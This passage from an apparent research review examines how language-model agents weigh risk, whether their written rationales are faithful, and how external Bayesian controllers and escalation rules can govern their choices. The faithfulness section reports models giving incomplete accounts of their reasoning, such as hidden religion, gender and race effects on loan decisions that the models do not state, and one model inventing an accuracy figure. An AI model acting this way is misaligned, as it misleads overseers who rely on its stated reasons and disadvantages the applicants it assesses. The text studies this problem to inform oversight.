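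The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with that standard at 0.86 to 1 and barely changed with order or wording. The choices of models without such training, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, correlated with it at below 0.5 and changed with both. The correlation for people was only 0.14, partly because the researchers chose gambles in which people tend to depart from the standard. Open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning differed in the same way, so this training is probably a major cause of the difference.

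Expected-utility theory allows an agent to dislike risk, so an agent can follow it without maximising average payoff. But no consistent attitude to risk explains a preference that changes with the order of the options. The evidence about order and wording is therefore stronger than the correlations, though it comes from variations of only three basic pairs of gambles.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was insensitive to gain and loss wording in these gambles, yet its advice changed in 32.6% of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. This is most likely because a gamble states every payoff, so a model can calculate the answer and ignore the wording. In a question about whether to accept a treatment or a job, the payoffs are too unclear to calculate a definite answer. Similarly, the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's tests applied its thresholds consistently under three wordings when the prompt stated the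 costs or odds.

### Described odds and past outcomes

An agent often has a record of past outcomes instead of a stated probability, so Ge and colleagues also presented the gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. For example, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 might appear as 15 payoffs of $100 and five of $0.

Every leading model made choices further from the payoff-maximising standard when it saw a list of outcomes. The change was moderate for the leading reasoning models and large for models without reasoning training. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also did considerably worse, whereas people came closer to the standard. The length of the list was probably not the problem, because many of the models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20.

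Even an agent that used such a list perfectly would learn little about rare harms. If the risk of harm were 0.1%, a list of 100 past deletions would usually contain no harmful one, just as DeLLMa's 64 random draws would usually miss an outcome that rare. The agent would need other information, such as how often similar deletions cause trouble elsewhere.

Asking for an explanation also changed the choices. In most of the models without reasoning training, a one-sentence explanation brought the choices closer to the standard, but a longer mathematical one often reduced the improvement. The study did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it, although only the former can influence the choice through their content.

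### Whether the stated reasons decided the case

A written rationale is faithful if it accurately reflects what determined the choice. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that affected the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not.

Incomplete explanations are a practical problem when models assess people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of them. The researchers checked whether the factor changed the tested model's decisions, and whether that model cited it in its reasoning. They counted a factor as unstated if the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of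 the pairs where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

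The unstated effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Those involving gender all favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity all favoured minorities. Effects of this size change few decisions, but they probably matter most for applicants close to the threshold, where a written rationale would be most useful. The models cited many other factors that affected their decisions. Training to reason made no clear difference, since QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unstated biases on loans as a comparable model without that training.

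Other experiments are more favourable to written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its decision in a similar case. They used 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted the second decision with and without the explanation, and the score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

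$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, for example, the gain is 35%, because 7 of the possible 20 percentage points were gained. The 18 models tested had gains of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's behaviour.

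Much of this benefit doesn't require the model to know its own reasons. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 models' explanations with those of unrelated models that had given the same answers, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was smaller for the other four model families, though the model's own explanations always produced the larger gain.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Randomness caused some of the failures, since no explanation can make a model fully predictable if its answers to the same question vary. But it did not cause most of the failures in the two models the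 researchers checked.

Written reasons can also identify evidence that a model used. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a system that predicts medical risks and writes a rationale for each prediction. When the researchers erased the measurements cited in the rationales for 1,000 patients and reran the system, its predictions changed substantially. Erasing the same number of measurements at random had almost no effect. This shows that the cited measurements affected the predictions, but the system could also have relied on something it didn't mention.

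Models can also roughly report how heavily they weigh different factors. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give particular weights to features such as the ceiling height of a flat. The weights the model reported correlated at 0.54 with those that guided its choices. A user could learn from such a report which features mattered most, but could not rely on it for exactly how many times worse one error is than another.

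### What written reasoning is good for

The strongest practical argument for written reasoning is that it can improve the choice. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reliably acted on its stated probabilities with reasoning but often failed to do so without it. Reasoning does not always help, though. In the DeLLMa experiments, GPT-4 chose poorly even when it listed the uncertain factors first.

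Written reasoning also lets a person check the states and odds, even if the rationale is unfaithful. An agent might write that nobody has opened the files for two years, that no backup exists, and that the risk of deleting them is 0.01%. A reviewer can look at the access log, ask why the agent didn't mention the legal department, and question such a low risk when there is no backup. But if something other than the written reasoning determined the agent's choice, correcting the 0.01% may not change what the agent does.

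## Computing the choice outside the model, and choosing when a belief is only a range

If a controller written in ordinary code computes the choice from stated probabilities and utilities, a reviewer who corrects a probability can be sure that the controller will use the correction when it chooses an action. In May 2026, Papamarkou and colleagues proposed building agents this way. In later coding experiments, such a controller helped most when checking a program was expensive, often by skipping the check. A controller can also work with a range of probabilities, because many choices depend only on whether the probability is above the decision threshold. But it can't make up for a possible state left out of the calculation or for a tool whose error rate nobody has measured.

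### A controller for writing code

Papamarkou and colleagues' main example of a controller separate from the language models is an assistant that writes a Python function. One model writes candidate code, another retrieves similar examples, a checker scans the code for dangerous passages, and a test runner determines whether the code works. The controller tracks a single unknown, $Y$, which is 1 if the code would pass all its tests and 0 otherwise.

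Each message $z$ from tool $i$ changes the controller's belief $r$ by a version of Bayes' rule:

$$r_t(y) \propto r_{t-1}(y)\,p_i(z \mid y)^{\alpha_i}$$

The term $p_i(z \mid y)$ is the observation model, the probability that the tool would send message $z$ if the outcome were $y$. A developer estimates it from past tasks with known results. The exponent $\alpha_i$ sets how much weight the controller gives the tool. At 1, the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule, and at 0 the controller ignores the tool.

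The published example has no numbers, but suppose the code has a 60% chance of passing, and the checker issues a warning for 20% of working programs and 60% of broken ones. A warning then divides the odds of passing by three, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the chance of passing falls to 33%. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall only to 46%.

A lower exponent can also prevent double counting. If a second tool repeats the warning, counting both in full lowers the chance of passing to 14%. Giving each an exponent of 0.5 leaves it at 33%, which is correct for one warning. But if the two warnings were independent, 14% would be right and the lower exponents would underweight the evidence. Setting the exponents therefore requires knowing how closely the tools' errors are related.

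Papamarkou and colleagues count correlated evidence and wrong observation models among the main limits of their proposal. An observation model requires estimates that are hard to make, such as how likely a particular paragraph of criticism would be if the code were broken. They suggest fitting a statistical model to past messages and outcomes, recalibrating it as new results arrive, and handing the task to a person when the belief looks fragile.

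The formula for the exponents also has a flaw as written. It lowers a tool's weight as its total past prediction loss grows, and each call can only add to that total. A tool with a thousand past calls would therefore get less weight than an equally accurate tool with ten. Using the average loss would avoid this.

### When another check is worth its price

Before acting, the controller can pay for more evidence. The value of information is the amount by which a check is expected to improve the decision:

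$$\text{VoI} = \sum_z P(z)\,\max_a EU(a \mid z) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

The first term is the average utility of choosing the best action after seeing the result $z$, and the second is the utility of choosing now. The controller should buy a check if this difference exceeds the price, and act once no remaining check is worth buying. Planning sequences of checks is slow, so Papamarkou and colleagues allow the controller to look only one step ahead. This can miss pairs of checks that are useful only together.

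Suppose deleting some files has a 5% chance of causing harm, and the gain G is 1. An access log would show recent use for 95% of the files that somebody needs, and for 10% of those that nobody needs. The value of reading it depends on the loss L:

| Loss | Best choice without the log | Expected utility with the log | Value of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Delete (+0.45) | +0.83 | 0.38 |
| 100 | Keep (0) | +0.605 | 0.605 |
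| 1,000 | Keep (0) | 0 | 0 |

A log showing no recent use lowers the risk from 5% to 0.29%. If the loss is 100, the threshold is 0.99%, so the agent can now delete the files. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, and the agent should keep the files whatever the log shows. The log is then worthless, because it could change the action only if it missed fewer than about 1.7% of the files that somebody needs.

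When the agent would otherwise stop, a check is worth at most G, because at best it recovers the gain the agent would give up by stopping. Raising the possible loss from 100 to 1,000,000 doesn't change this limit.

Dixon gives the standard result that extra information, before subtracting its price, never lowers an optimal decision maker's expected utility, provided the decision maker interprets it correctly. If the log missed 30% of the needed files, a controller that still assumed 5% would delete after a clean log. With a loss of 100 for deleting a needed file, its average utility would be −0.645 instead of 0.

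*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation to decide when a model should ask its user another question. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stated probabilities for what the user wanted, simulated possible answers and revised the probabilities after each answer. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease and recommending a flight. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each setting.

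It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, Gemini scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. Unless the result was due to chance, Gemini overestimated how much the answers would help.

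*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports that a rule based on the value of information scored 3.0 to 4.2 points lower than a rule with a fixed budget of interruptions, when both burdened the user equally. Its test differs from those behind the favourable results, which it seems to contradict. Its value-of-information rule judged a question by how much it would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, without considering how bad a mistake would be.

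### Whether an agent needs an explicit belief

Papamarkou and colleagues doubt the rival view that good prompts are enough, except for short tasks with low stakes. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this doubt. Seven agents were given a search tool that had stopped returning anything useful. They called its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of the questions.

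Telling the agents to answer after five useless results worked only partly. Code that left answering as their only option at that point made all the agents more successful with a failing tool. Across six patterns of tool failure, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate from 50% to 60%. This is evidence for putting the rule in code, but not for using probabilities, because the code only counted useless results.

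Another rival view is that an agent can choose well without any explicit belief. Reinforcement learning, for example, can train a policy by trial and error without computing a probability for the unknown facts. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that an explicit belief is most useful when an agent has to decide whether more evidence is worth gathering or when to involve a person. An explicit belief also makes it easier to adapt when the stakes change. If L rises from 10 to 1,000, the controller needs only a new threshold, whereas a policy trained at the old stakes may need retraining.

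The proposal included no experiment, but *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the idea with six models and nine sets of programming problems. A correct solution was worth 100 points. The controller could run lightweight checks, request a new version, run the more demanding full tests or give up. It used a separate set of problems to learn how reliable each check was.

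Measuring the reviewer's reliability mattered because Claude Haiku 4.5, when reviewing Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs for hard contest problems, approved wrong programs slightly more often than right ones. A controller that had measured this would not treat approval as evidence that a program was correct.

The controller usually did best when the full tests cost at least as much as a correct solution was worth. When they cost less than that but at least a tenth of it, running them only if the public tests passed often did as well as the controller or better. When they cost less than a tenth, always running them was usually best.

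The largest gains came on SWE-Bench, where models repair real software projects. Running the full tests deducted 90 points, and the controller beat a policy of always testing by 43 to 75 points per problem. But with that deduction, testing is worthwhile only if a repair has at least a 90% chance of being right, and Claude Haiku 4.5's repairs on one version of the benchmark were right only 21% of the time. Always testing them would lose about 69 points per problem, and the reported gain was 67. Most of the gain therefore probably came from declining to test, which was the right decision under these payoffs but did not solve more problems.

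On the other benchmarks, a controller that planned several steps ahead scored between about 5 points below and 12 points above a policy of always testing. A controller that looked only one step ahead scored up to 19 points below that policy.

A controller can also use a model's activations instead of its stated confidence. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), accuracy was 90.4% when a probe decided when to use a tool and 87.1% when the model was asked whether it could manage without tools, with about the same number of calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) points out that predicting whether a call will help is harder, because this also depends on what the tool returns.

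### Choosing with a range of probabilities

If a model calls harm "very unlikely", the evidence may support only a range, such as 0% to 10%. If going ahead gains 1 without harm and loses $L$ with harm, its expected utility is 1 when the probability of harm is 0% and $0.9 - 0.1L$ when it is 10%.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for maxmin expected utility, a rule that relaxes the independence axiom. Under this rule, the agent ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over the range and picks the highest-ranked action. If the loss is 1,000, the lowest value for going ahead is −99.1, so the agent stops. If the loss is 10, the lowest value is −0.1, so the agent also stops, although going ahead has an expected utility of +0.45 at the midpoint of 5%. When stopping always scores 0, the agent in effect treats the top of the range as the probability of harm.

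The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed counting an option as admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the range. Here, going ahead is best at 0% and stopping is best at 10%, so both are admissible whether the loss is 10 or 1,000, and the rule doesn't rank them. As Helzner explains, two admissible options in Levi's theory may be incomparable rather than equally good. The agent can then choose between them by a further criterion, such as comparing their worst possible outcomes, which favours stopping. It can also recognise that its evidence doesn't settle the choice, and look for more.

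Bayesians object that maxmin ignores how plausible the different probabilities are. Expected utility is linear in the probability, so only the average probability matters for a single choice. An agent that finds every value from 0% to 10% equally plausible should act on 5%, and if it stops when the loss is 10, it gives up 0.45 in expected utility. A defender of maxmin can reply that the agent may have no basis for weighting the values. But for a verbalised belief, a developer can often find a basis by checking how often harm followed when the model used the same phrase.

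Maxmin can also compare two actions using a different belief for each. In the university example, needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. If the chance of dropping out is between 0% and 10%, support has its highest expected cost, 100, at 0%, and doing nothing has its highest, also 100, at 10%. The two actions therefore tie under maxmin, although at the midpoint of 5% the expected cost is 50 for doing nothing and 95 for support.

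This disagreement matters less in the deletion example with a loss of 1,000. Going ahead has an expected utility of −49 even at the midpoint of 5%, so a Bayesian who acts on the midpoint also stops.

### Finding the break-even point first

A range causes difficulty only if it contains the decision threshold. Break-even analysis therefore starts by computing the threshold, and the only remaining question is whether the probability is above it. If the loss is 10 times the gain, the threshold is 9.1%, so an agent can go ahead when the risk is "0% to 5%" and should stop when it is "20% to 60%". If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the threshold is about 0.1%, so "1% to 5%" is precise enough for the agent to stop, but "0% to 1%" doesn't settle the choice.

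The same method works when the loss is harder to judge than the probability. Going ahead is better only if

$$\frac{L}{G} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right side is 99 when the risk is 1% and 19 when it is 5%. If the risk is somewhere between 1% and 5%, the agent should go ahead when the loss is less than 19 times the gain and stop when it is more than 99 times the gain. Someone may be unable to say whether losing an archive would be 300 or 3,000 times as bad as paying for its storage, but can still say that it would be more than 99 times as bad.

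A programmer should ask the model for its probability before mentioning the threshold, ideally in a separate conversation, because payoffs can shift the probability it states. If the model can't tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% risk, asking whether the risk is above 0.1% won't enable it to.

### When to involve a person

An agent whose evidence doesn't settle the choice can pass it to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for this when the person is always right. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least

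$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the person's time and $c_w$ is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent needs to be 75% sure. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the agent needs to be 99.9% sure.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Most prompts stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. GPT-5 mini passed half its cases to a person when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5 nano did so at about 91%. Replacing one model with the other could greatly change how many cases people have to review.

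The researchers then told GPT-5 mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating to a person, and let it reason for longer. It chose correctly between acting and escalating in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. Code could apply the formula to the stated accuracy without making these mistakes.

People make errors too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a rule for handing a task to a stronger model, which also applies to a fallible person. When the agent is about to answer, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below

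$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $q$ is the helper's chance of being right, $\gamma$ is the price of help and $L$ is the loss from a wrong answer. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time, a review costs 1 and an error costs 100, the agent should hand over below 94%. As errors become more costly, this threshold approaches 95%, not 100%, because a reviewer who is less reliable than the agent would make the result worse. The rule assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on every case.

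Some high-stakes choices aren't worth a person's review. In the deletion example, a review can't be worth more than the storage it might free. If that storage is worth only a few cents, the agent should keep the files without asking. A review is worth more when every option could do serious harm, such as when a patient may be seriously ill but the treatment is dangerous.

### Panels of model estimates

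A single estimate gives little idea of how uncertain it is, so analysts often consult a panel. In the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their figures. A study usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz instead had a language model play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and also used a model as the mediator.

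For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average of five personas' first estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates on cybersecurity tests. However, the personas' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Applying maxmin to such a range would offer less protection than it seems to, because the true value is often outside the range.

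Discussion can also make a panel look more certain than it should. In a study of ransomware risks, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the mediator's summary and 0.5 after. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Agreement among personas on one model is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round differences and by the disagreement between models.

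A panel of different models may need only a few. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) proves that two complementary sources are enough for nearly optimal evidence gathering when the required confidence is very high.

The written reasons can reveal a misunderstanding that is not apparent from the estimates alone. When estimating ransom payments, the panels gave figures far below those of human experts. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the payment is $550,000. The written reasons showed that four of the five personas in each panel had started from the product of these two figures, $165,000, instead of the amount a paying victim hands over. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the experts' median.

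### What a controller can't repair

Better calibration can't fix a bad list of states because, as Dixon points out, the error carries into every later step. If no state includes the legal department's need for the files, neither another check nor a maxmin rule will account for it unless somebody revises the list.

Estimates also need relevant evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI agents and the tests, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true success rates on one test fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels still returned numbers, and a controller would have accepted them.

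DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar problem after training Qwen3.5-9B to calculate whether to involve a person. When the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, the model chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of problem absent from its training. Without that figure, the model made one up, used it in the calculation, and chose correctly about 84% of the time.
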